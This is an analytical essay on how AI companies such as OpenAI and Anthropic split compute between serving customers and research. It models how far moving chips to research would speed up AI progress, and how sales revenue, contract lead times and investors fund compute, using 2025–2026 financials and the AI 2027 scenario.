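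Anthropic's accounting differs from OpenAI's in a way that makes the two companies look more alike than they are. When customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts all the revenue as its own. Epoch AI estimated that this business used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, based on the $360 million that Anthropic paid its cloud partners as their share of revenue in 2025. Excluding that 10% lowers the share of Anthropic's compute used to serve customers from 40% to about 33%. Of the compute that each company controlled in 2025, Anthropic therefore used about a third to serve customers, while OpenAI used about half.

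Free users probably explain much of OpenAI's larger share. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products had around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing, and their requests count as serving. This doesn't affect the comparison with AI 2027, which also counts all outside use as serving, but it does affect the opportunity cost. OpenAI could slow down or limit free use and lose little revenue at first, although it would lose people who might later pay or see advertisements. An unknown fraction of the half that goes to serving brings in money.

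After these adjustments, the increase at OpenAI still looks real. But the evidence for it comes from one company over two years, and the estimate for the second year is only that the split was "roughly" even. Epoch AI's breakdown for Anthropic covers only 2025, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic's share was rising too. The figures don't contradict the scenario's main prediction that the serving share will fall sharply in 2027, once AI agents do most of the research. But a real company may enter that period with far more of its compute committed to customers than OpenBrain had.

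### What is known about 2026

Total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Figures for how that spending is divided between research and serving are much harder to find.

Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus give a single expense for compute and infrastructure, $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra notes that this covers more than serving customers. The serving share depends on the gross margin Anthropic earned on its $17 billion of revenue. Serving would have cost $3.4 billion at a margin of 80%, about a third of the compute expense, and $6.8 billion at a margin of 60%, more than two thirds.

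The margin must have improved since 2025. At the old 40% margin, serving would have cost $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute that quarter. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo's newsletter about the prospectus, gives a much higher margin. If that margin covers everything Anthropic spends on serving, the serving share was low, but if it leaves out some of the cost, such as free use, the share was higher than it looks.

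Prices also distort the 2026 figures. Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, about half of the quarter's compute expense. Short-term compute costs more than compute under long contracts, so if Anthropic rented it mostly to meet customer demand, serving would account for a larger share of its compute spending than of its chips.

The available figures for OpenAI are totals, which don't show whether research or customers received most of the new compute. Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) describes a sharp acceleration in spending in the second half of the year.

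SpaceX has made a more visible choice by renting compute to Anthropic. Its AI division, SpaceXAI, used about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The capacity it agreed to rent to Anthropic in 2026 includes part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which holds around 300,000 H100e, equivalent to nearly half of that earlier total. SpaceX gave up this capacity while planning to expand the partly rented site to about 1.4 million H100e. A developer that is behind in both sales and research can apparently earn more by renting chips to a leader than by using them. SpaceX receives the same revenue whether Anthropic uses the chips to serve Claude's customers or to run experiments.

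Company accounts are also a poor guide to how much compute internal agents use, because companies would normally count these agents' inference under research and development. Dean expected AI researchers to take 4% of the leading company's compute in 2026. One published example from Anthropic is much smaller. In September 2026 the company reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological datasets, according to Sacra. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price customers pay for output from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, those tokens would cost about $10,500. Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on compute at the time, so at that token price it would need more than 350 groups of this size, working around the clock, to reach 4%.

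The example shows that a company can run hundreds of internal agents for a day with trivial lost sales. But it comes from biology, and agents doing AI research may use many more tokens per task. The $10,500 also excludes any experiments such agents start, so the example doesn't show that Anthropic's internal agents use little compute in total.

A company in OpenAI's position could still reach the low serving share that AI 2027 expects without taking chips away from customers. Epoch AI expected computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold again in 2026. If a company starts with half of its compute serving customers, quadruples the total within a year and gives all the new chips to research, the serving share falls to 12.5%, close to Dean's figure of 13% for the end of 2027. Customers would get none of the new chips, after a year in which they had received about two thirds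 of OpenAI's additional spending.

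## How much research speeds up when chips move from customers to research

When a company moves chips from customers to research, its research speeds up, but by less than the increase in research compute. If the pace of research grows with the square root of research compute, OpenBrain would speed up its research by about 17% by ending all sales in late 2027. A company that uses half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, would gain about 41%. The square root is a rough assumption. The real gain depends on how far good researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, and nobody has measured that reliably.

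### AI researchers and the experiments they run

Once AI does most of the research, a company can use extra research compute to run more AI researchers or more of the experiments they design. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate inputs, alongside human researchers. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers, but they cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it may still be small.

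Dean's 6% limit for AI researchers protects the compute for experiments. Under this limit, OpenBrain runs about 300,000 copies of its model in the first quarter of 2027 and has about 1 million H100e for experiments, or roughly 3 per copy. By the last quarter, it runs 600,000 copies and has 5.25 million H100e for experiments, or almost 9 per copy. If OpenBrain doubled the number of copies in that quarter by taking chips from experiments, each copy would have fewer than 4.

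AI 2027 illustrates how little extra labour can achieve. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That is as much coding as 1.5 million such coders could do at normal speed, at a company with roughly 3,000 employees. Yet the research multiplier is only 4, partly because it includes the time experiments take, which faster coding does little to shorten. Agent-3 is also weak at research taste, the judgement about what to study and which experiments to run, so OpenBrain keeps its human engineers.

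The multiplier then rises from 4 to 2,000 by the last quarter of the year. Meanwhile, the number of copies doubles, each copy runs almost twice as fast, and experiment compute grows a little more than fivefold. Extra chips could therefore explain about a fivefold rise at most, and the remaining hundredfold has to come from more capable AI researchers. On these figures, moving the chips that serve customers to research would make only a small difference to the takeoff.

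The scenario's multipliers are guesses, and AI Futures Project has since lowered some of them. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

### A formula for research output

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to make an output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write one for AI research:

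Rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the company's algorithms, K is its research compute, L is its cognitive labour (human or AI), and θ is a constant that sets the scale. If the exponent φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage improvement in A takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for people or agents duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 41%.

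F combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ shows how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%.

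When σ is well above 1, a laboratory with few chips can compensate by adding researchers to choose experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many researchers the company adds. In the extreme case where σ is 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

This ceiling affects whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips. If σ is below 1, acceleration requires φ to be above 1, and then even a fixed team of humans would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible. If σ is above 1, φ and λ only need to add up to more than 1, which they consider possible.

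One estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and the estimate is based on how strongly the companies shifted their spending towards chips in response. The resulting σ was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

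They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning those close in size to its largest training runs. The largest runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers, even though chips became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value near 0 would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

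Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, which explains some of its very close fit. The ratio looks wrong, because Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. This error could bias both estimates, but only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

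In another paper, written with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both. Their answers would help companies choose between using chips for customers and using them for research.

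Until then, how a company divides its chips is indirect evidence of how strongly research responds to compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to how strongly output responds to it. In late 2027 OpenBrain uses 35% of its compute for experiments and 6% for AI researchers, so experiments get about 85% of the compute spent on the two. If that were the best division, 1% more experiment compute would add about 0.85% to research effort. This estimate counts only two of the uses of research compute and relies on Dean's guess about the division.

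### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop a takeoff

Epoch AI has argued that limited compute could stop a takeoff driven by software alone. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, it argued, the acceleration would end before algorithms became even ten times as efficient.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, replies to this argument. It calculates how fast AI research could go with today's chips and unlimited superintelligent researchers, assuming compute and labour have equal weight. The limit is about six times today's pace at the manufacturing value, and between 2 and 100 times using other economic estimates.

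Forethought considers a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible and doubts that it is even as low as 30, because unlimited researchers could design much better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software. A washing machine factory has no real equivalent to running a smaller experiment. Forethought bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the lower limit instead. The result is also sensitive to the equal weights used in the calculation. With a weight of 30% on compute, the manufacturing elasticity gives a limit of about 20 times today's pace, and with 70% it gives 2.4 times.

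Another reason manufacturing studies are a poor guide is that they usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff could multiply cognitive labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

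The argument about near-frontier experiments is harder to settle. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so compute stops being a fixed limit. A sceptic can answer that researchers need to test ideas at close to full scale, which grows along with algorithmic efficiency. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past ten years. Companies can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

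That is good evidence against a very strict limit, but the number of AI researchers also grew quickly in those years, which could have hidden a milder one. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If some improvements help only large models, researchers who rely on small experiments will miss them.

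Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow a takeoff while total cognitive labour was 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but could slow it a great deal at 100,000 times. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an earlier Forethought report, identifies another obstacle in the months it could take to train each new generation of models.

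The compute for running AI researchers could also be scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a company with a fixed stock of chips for running them. As AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task, the company has to spread those chips over more tasks. Acceleration continues only if efficiency, the work AI gets out of each chip, also rises quickly enough. It continues in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. The model leaves out any shortage of experiments, so 49% is probably too high overall. If AI labour is as scarce as Tadepalli suggests, OpenBrain might do better to use more than 6% of its compute to run AI researchers.

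### How well AI uses experiment compute

A company can also get more out of its experiments by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight open-ended research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote the code and ran it on one H100. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall.

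Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, while a human attempt cost $9,123 including the expert's pay. The leading models had become much quicker at reaching a good result, with their multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

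One of the tests comes close to measuring whether AI labour can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer while its experiments were running. The model used its experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently (confidence interval 0.86 to 2.18), and the total cost rose by 53%. The interval includes 1, so there may have been no gain, but the result fits the idea that more thinking can replace some experiments.

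The tasks are easier than real AI research in that each has a clear score that the researcher can check quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the difference was not statistically significant and the human experts had not faced the same handicap. Unlike the strongest humans, the models rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was just noise. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either. TasteVal also assigns the problem, so it doesn't test whether researchers can pick one worth solving.

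Its multiplier measures speed on the same chip, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time. Doubling the number of chips would speed up research less. Chips taken from customers mostly let a company run more experiments side by side, and a researcher learns less from ten simultaneous experiments than from ten in a row, each designed in light of the last. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, a company would need about five times as many chips to speed up its research 2.3-fold. Better judgement could therefore be worth far more than the chips that serve customers, if the results on these small tasks carry over to a large laboratory.

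Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The chance that better research taste alone could keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the skills they did not measure improve just as quickly.

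### What ending sales would add

If OpenBrain ended all sales in the last quarter of 2027 and used those chips for experiments, the share of its compute going to experiments would rise from 35% to 48%, a factor of 1.37. The square root of 1.37 is 1.17, so research would go about 17% faster. OpenBrain would finish a quarter's worth of research about 13 days early.

A company that serves customers with half its compute could double its research compute by ending sales. Its research would then run about 1.41 times as fast (the square root of 2), so it would finish three months of work about 27 days early.

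The square root follows from the production function if σ is 1, compute and labour have equal weight, and there is no duplication. It also follows if the company expands AI researchers and experiments together and λ is 0.5. In that case σ hardly matters, because neither input runs short of the other. Other exponents give quite different results:

| Exponent on compute | OpenBrain ends sales (1.37 times the experiment compute) | Company serving customers with half its compute ends sales (twice the research compute) |
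|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% faster | 23% faster |
| 0.5 (square root) | 17% faster | 41% faster |
| 0.85 | 31% faster | 80% faster |
| 1 | 37% faster | 100% faster |

OpenBrain's split of compute between experiments and AI researchers implies the exponent of 0.85, before accounting for duplication. Duplication would lower it, bringing it back to roughly 0.5 if λ is about 0.6.

People who think a shortage of experiments would prevent a takeoff should expect a larger percentage gain in research speed from moving chips to research. Suppose cognitive labour has grown a thousandfold, labour and compute have equal weights, no work is duplicated, and OpenBrain adds 37% to its experiment compute. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is about 0.7, as in manufacturing, research speeds up by 34%. If it is 2.58, as Whitfill and Wu estimate, research speeds up by only 0.5%, because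 the abundant labour has already substituted for most of the missing compute.

These examples assume that the customers' chips are suitable for research, which is less certain for experiments that involve training. For a company that still relies on human researchers, 41% is probably too high, because doubling its chips would not double its staff.

OpenBrain could also use more chips for experiments without taking any from customers. If it moved half of the 20% of its chips that it uses for training runs to experiments, research would speed up by about 13% under the square-root assumption. It would lose no revenue at first, but its current model would improve more slowly.

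The gain from ending sales is also modest compared with the normal growth in chips. OpenBrain would free 1.95 million H100e, about as many as it added to its experiments over the previous quarter. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year and it keeps the same split between customers and research, its research compute doubles every six months. If half its compute served customers, ending sales would give it that doubling about six months early. It would keep this advantage only if it could continue buying chips at the same rate without revenue from customers.

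## What sales bring in, and how long the money takes to become chips

An AI company that orders new compute under a long contract typically waits 12 to 18 months for it. Renting chips that are already running takes only weeks but costs much more. If a takeoff lasted a year, sales during it could pay for the chips a company already uses and some rented ones, but most newly built chips would arrive too late.

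Anthropic is the best case to follow because it has published a prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares to the public. It published the prospectus in October 2026 and amended it twice in November.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

Anthropic's revenue overtook its spending on compute in early 2026. The 2025 figures below come from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, reported in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter totals, using the compute expense in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

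| Period | Revenue | Compute expense | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.60 | −$8.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 | −$0.6 billion |

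In the second quarter, about 48 cents of each dollar from customers went to compute and 43 cents to other expenses, such as pay and marketing, leaving about 8 cents as operating profit.

Much of Anthropic's spending on compute already goes to research. Kahn puts the direct cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which matches the 85% margin in Palazzolo's newsletter. Anthropic's total compute cost was 55 cents per dollar of revenue. The other 40 cents went mostly to research, though some of it may have paid for serving free users. Sales therefore support research without delay by paying the rent on research chips that are already running, and the long wait applies only to additional chips.

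OpenAI's sales have covered less of its research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the roughly four months in 2025 when the GPT-5 models were its newest, and that running them cost about half of that. The remaining $3 billion was less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before the launch, and a model that is replaced after a few months has little time to earn back its cost.

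Anthropic's profits are also too small to buy many chips outright. Its operating profit in the second quarter would have covered nine days of compute in the third. Anthropic gets most of its future compute by promising to pay for it later. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The firms that build the data centres can borrow because Anthropic has promised to be their tenant.

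Lenders don't always accept that promise alone. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, one company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, so the lenders are relying more on Broadcom than on Anthropic's customers.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. They rose partly because the company kept signing contracts. Its minimum payment to Google was $111.1 billion in the September draft, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story. By November it was $121.3 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But the totals differ mainly because they count different things. *OpenAI and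 Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from AIStockWire, a newsletter that tracks compute contracts, helps explain the largest total.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud compute from the main partners, without leases |
| $518 billion | KSL | Contracts with six partners in the September draft |
| $542 to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion for deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
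| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments in the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchases and leases in the amendment of November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | AIStockWire | Purchases and leases in the amendment of November 10 |

The $800 billion is probably the $475 billion of cloud purchases plus the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, which add up to $796 billion. Kahn gives "as much as $750 billion" for purchases and leases together. Half of the latest total, $451.2 billion, is future payments on leases that had not begun by the end of September.

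Only a small part of this money is due soon. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first year's payments slightly exceed its revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so Anthropic needs more sales or investors' money to pay for what it has already ordered.

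Anthropic can't easily cancel most of these contracts. The September draft described about 80% of the $518 billion as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. That share matches the combined $413.7 billion in contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, four of the six partners. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's compute than it agreed to, it must pay the difference. It can end its contract with any of the three cloud companies if that company seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem, and it can drop some of Microsoft's capacity if Microsoft fails to deliver it.

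The SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave, generally requiring only 90 days' notice. They were worth up to $84.5 billion in the draft and up to $120.5 billion by October. Some of the data-centre leases also depend on the landlord obtaining financing or permits. AIStockWire's own count, which excludes data-centre leases, classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

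Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has committed to spend. In June 2026 they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic earned in that quarter. Anthropic says in its prospectus that to meet its own commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, so losing either could have left a large gap.

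These contracts require Anthropic to pay for the chips but don't require it to use them for customers. If it moved all of them to research, it would owe its suppliers the same amount but have no sales revenue to pay them with. A company that has ordered this much compute is therefore under more pressure to keep selling than one that has ordered little.

### From contract to working chip

Anthropic says it typically secures compute 12 to 18 months before the compute becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Individual contracts vary widely. The details of the Google and Broadcom deal below come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic.

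| Supplier | Date of deal | Compute arrives | Wait for the first chips | Wait for the last chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, existing data centres | May 2026 | May and June 2026 | Weeks | About a month |
| TeraWulf, 401 megawatts in Kentucky | Disclosed in July 2026 | 2027 and 2028 | At least 5 months | Up to 2.5 years |
| Google and Broadcom, about 3.5 gigawatts | April 2026 | 2027 to 2031 | At least 8 months | Up to 5.7 years |

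SpaceX could deliver quickly because the chips were already running. According to its prospectus, which Willison quotes, Anthropic would pay a reduced fee while the capacity increased in May and June. In the other two deals, capacity will arrive in stages over several years, so a single figure for the delay is misleading. A company may receive its first chips in under a year and wait several more years for the rest.

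Anthropic can sign a contract for compute as soon as it expects higher sales, before customers have paid, provided the supplier believes Anthropic will pay. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company rushing to find compute after unexpected demand for its coding and office agents. Strong sales in the spring of 2026 thus led to contracts within months, but much of the compute they cover will arrive in 2027 or later.

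Anthropic filled part of the gap with the $5 billion of short-term compute that lowered its third-quarter margin. It is building up its own leased data centres partly to replace this expensive capacity, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Revenue from a fast takeoff could pay for many chips before the takeoff ended only if the company rented compute short-term. In AI 2027, OpenBrain begins using Agent-2 in January 2027. If it ordered new capacity that month with the usual lead time, the chips would arrive between January and July 2028. Agent-5 already exists by then in the race ending, and even the slower ending reaches superintelligence in April 2028. Except for rented chips, OpenBrain's supply during 2027 depends on orders it placed in 2025 and 2026.

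Renting also requires an owner who would rather have the money than the chips, as SpaceX did in 2026. In a takeoff, SpaceX and other owners would be tempted to keep their chips for their own research. The price of short-term compute would probably rise steeply, and a company with high revenue would have an advantage in bidding for the compute still available to rent.

### Revenue per chip

The value of selling also depends on how much each chip earns. Dean's figures don't include this, but dividing his revenue projections by the average number of chips serving customers gives it.

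| Year in AI 2027 | Revenue | Average serving compute | Revenue per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion | 82,500 H100e | $48,000 |
| 2026 | $45 billion | 1.12 million H100e | $40,000 |
| 2027 | $140 billion | 1.8 million H100e | $78,000 |

The 2027 average comes from the four quarterly figures. Using the online edition's $35 billion of revenue would lower the 2026 figure to $31,000 and make the rise in 2027 even steeper.

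OpenAI actually earned less per chip in 2025. Its chip stock grew about fourfold that year, to about 1.74 million H100e, which implies an average of 940,000. If half of that average served customers, its $13 billion of revenue comes to about $28,000 per H100e. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips gives $22,000 to $39,000. Serving free users lowers this figure.

The same calculation gives a cost of $17,000 a year for each H100e, since OpenAI spent about $8 billion on serving. Revenue per chip then follows from the gross margin:

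Revenue per H100e = yearly cost per H100e ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If each chip costs $17,000, OpenBrain would need a margin of about 58% to bring in $40,000 of revenue per chip and 78% to bring in $78,000. Dylan Patel's figures for Anthropic imply a margin of 70% to 80% on chips that serve customers. Anthropic's overall margin of 85% in the first half of 2026 would mean revenue of $113,000 per H100e at the same cost. So $78,000 is high by OpenAI's standards but not by Anthropic's, provided that the 85% margin accounts for the cost of all the compute customers use.

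Dean's chips are cheaper. In his figures, $40 billion of compute spending in 2026 buys an average of 4 million H100e, or $10,000 per H100e, so OpenBrain already has a margin of about 75% that year. If that cost stayed the same, earning $78,000 per H100e in 2027 would require a margin of 87%.

For revenue per chip to double in a year, each chip has to produce more output, or the output has to sell at a higher price. Suppose better software and smaller models let a chip generate five times as much output. OpenBrain could then cut its prices by 60% and still earn twice as much per chip. But it has 1.6 times as many chips serving customers, so customers would have to buy eight times as much output as the year before.

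Competition could prevent this. OpenBrain's rivals are only three to nine months behind, and once they sell a similar model, customers can demand lower prices as output gets cheaper to produce. Anthropic has started to feel this pressure. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. That is less than 4% of third-quarter revenue, so it doesn't yet threaten the margin.

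OpenBrain could avoid the pressure by selling a few customers abilities that nobody else has, at very high prices, as Dean expects for cyber defence. In that case the $78,000 depends on OpenBrain's lead, so it is not an estimate of what an ordinary AI company could earn by adding a chip.

### Whether investors can replace customers

A company that expects a takeoff might prefer to raise money from investors and use all its chips for research. Investors have supplied enough money to do this for a while. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is almost five times its revenue in the previous quarter. It already had $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line.

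That money would last about two years without any sales. Anthropic would owe $70.7 billion for compute and leases in the first year and about $117 billion a year after that. Its other costs, excluding the charges for matching employees' donations, were running at about $22 billion a year in the third quarter. Together these would use $93 billion of the $228 billion in the first year, leaving $135 billion, slightly less than the roughly $139 billion needed for the second. This estimate is rough because banks could withdraw the credit line, and Anthropic could save money by ending its SpaceX contracts.

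The takeoff in AI 2027 lasts less than two years, so a company in Anthropic's position could stop selling during a takeoff of that length without running out of money, if it judged the timing correctly. But Anthropic was able to raise so much money only after its sales had grown more than tenfold in a year.

Companies with little revenue have also raised money for research, but much less. In the first half of 2025, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent seven times its revenue on compute. MiniMax spent more than three times its revenue in the first nine months of that year. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. It had raised about $3 billion by then, enough to pay for four weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

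Safe Superintelligence shows that investors will fund a company without current sales, but they must expect it to earn a profit eventually, through sales or some other way. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), which is 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Nobody would pay that much for the present business alone, so most of the price must reflect sales that investors expect in later years.

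Those investors also knew that Anthropic intended to automate AI research, which Mowshowitz considers the core of its business plan. In the November 2 amendment, the company added that it may imminently reach the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for adding safeguards as models improve. Investors still bought the shares, at a price above the expected range.

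Investors might still have rejected a plan to stop selling. Anthropic offered them automated research and fast-growing revenue together, so the share price doesn't show what either would be worth alone. There is a little evidence about how they react to weaker sales. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's expected value on prediction markets fell by only about 4% after the news of its disappointing third-quarter revenue, though traders had already expected a poor quarter. A slowdown from 144% growth in one quarter to about 47% in the next is also very different from having no revenue.

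Some of Anthropic's investors are also suppliers and customers, so they might not keep investing without sales. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more depending on milestones. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Amazon also sells access to Claude, so it has another reason to want the model on the market.

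A company can therefore replace sales revenue with investment most easily if it has recently had many customers. A company that never sold anything would probably enter the takeoff with far fewer chips. One that stopped selling when the takeoff began could rely on the money and contracts that its earlier sales had helped it obtain.

### Usage data

Selling also lets a company see which tasks customers give its agents, where the agents fail, and which answers customers accept or correct. Some of this data can be used for training, which may especially help coding agents because a customer's tests often show whether the code worked.

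The customers who pay most may provide the least training data. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans for permission to train on their conversations, but the change did not apply to business customers. Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Collecting more data from them could also reduce sales. Mowshowitz mentions data retention for the Fable model among the problems surrounding Anthropic's weak third quarter.

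Even when a company can't train on individual conversations, overall statistics can help it decide what to improve. In a study of how researchers use Claude, Anthropic found that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions, EconoTimes reported. A company needs enough customers to represent the market to collect such statistics, but it doesn't need to use half its chips serving them, because it learns much less from the millionth request to fix a common error than from the first thousand.

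Customers' data is also less useful for automating AI research than for improving a general product. Few customers train large models, while a developer's own agents do so every day and leave complete records of their experiments. A company that stopped selling would lose usage data from accountants and lawyers but keep the records most relevant to building a model that does AI research. Usage data is therefore a good reason to keep some models on sale, but a weak reason to give customers a large share of the chips.

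## When selling beats reserving: a worked decision rule

Selling beats reserving when each chip that serves customers earns enough to buy several chips later, and those chips arrive in time to be useful. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, it needs roughly two or three later chips for each one it gives up to customers. In a twelve-month takeoff, newly ordered chips arrive too late, so reserving is better no matter how much customers pay.

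### What else a chip could do

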